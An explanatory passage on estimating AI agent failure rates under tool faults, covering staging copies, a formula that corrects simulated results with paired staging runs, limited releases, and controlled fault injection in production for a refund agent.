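A staging system is a private copy of the production software, usually with test accounts and invented data. Engineers can break its tools without affecting customers, and the agent runs inside its usual framework. The framework matters because it changes what an agent sees after a fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, and a function in OpenAI's Agents SDK that turns a tool error into a message for the model.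 An injector that writes its error directly into the agent's conversation would bypass both.

Staging systems have less traffic and tidier data than production, so they may never show the overload that causes real timeouts. They can also cause harm if engineers configure them badly. For example, a test refund will send real money if the staging copy still has the key to the live payments service.

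The shop can also use a small number of staging runs to correct a larger number of simulated ones. In its simplest form, the correction is:

r̂ = s̄ + (1/m) · Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

Here s̄ is the failure rate in all the simulated runs. The shop repeats m of those tasks in staging. For each repeated task i, rᵢ is 1 if it fails in staging and 0 if it succeeds, and sᵢ is its result in simulation, coded the same way. Suppose 30% of 1,000 simulated tasks fail. Of the 50 tasks repeated in staging, 16 failed in simulation and 21 fail in staging, a difference of 10 percentage points. Adding this to 30% gives a corrected failure rate of 40%.

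This works well only if tasks that fail in simulation also tend to fail in staging. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents in the physical world, describes a robotics method called SureSim that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real trials. When the simulated results predicted the real ones poorly, adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than using the real trials alone. The paper also describes a learned simulator whose results had a correlation of 0.86 with a robot's real performance across conditions but underestimated how often the robot succeeded. Such a simulator could help researchers compare conditions, but they would need real trials to estimate a success rate.

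### Limited releases

In a limited release, the agent handles a small share of real work while staff do the rest. This is the most direct way to measure the failure rate, since the tasks, tools and faults are all real. Mistakes can affect real customers, so the shop should start with tasks whose mistakes it can reverse. Staff also need to check a sample of answers that look normal, because no error log will show that the agent calculated a refund total from only half of a list.

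Rare faults make this slow. If 0.2% of calls hit a fault and each task takes 10 calls, the shop needs about 5,000 tasks to observe 100 affected ones. A short release can also miss shared outages. If each day independently has a 1 in 50 chance of an outage, the chance of no outage during a two-week release is 75% (0.98¹⁴).

### Fault injection in production

Injecting faults into the live system, as Netflix did, avoids the wait. The shop could break the orders tool for a small, random group of tasks and compare them with a control group. If a fault occurs in every selected task, 100 tasks are enough to estimate q to within about 10 percentage points. The shop would still have to take the natural fault rate from its records.

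The drawback is that the shop causes the failures itself. If q is 40%, the experiment will make about 40 of those 100 tasks fail. A measure of normal service like Netflix's count of video starts could miss a refund agent's mistakes, because a wrong total arrives as promptly as a right one. The shop could limit the harm by injecting faults only into tasks that read data, having staff check each total before anyone uses it, and stopping the experiment after a set number of errors. Injecting a lost reply after a real payment would be much harder to justify, since an agent that retries could send the customer's money twice.
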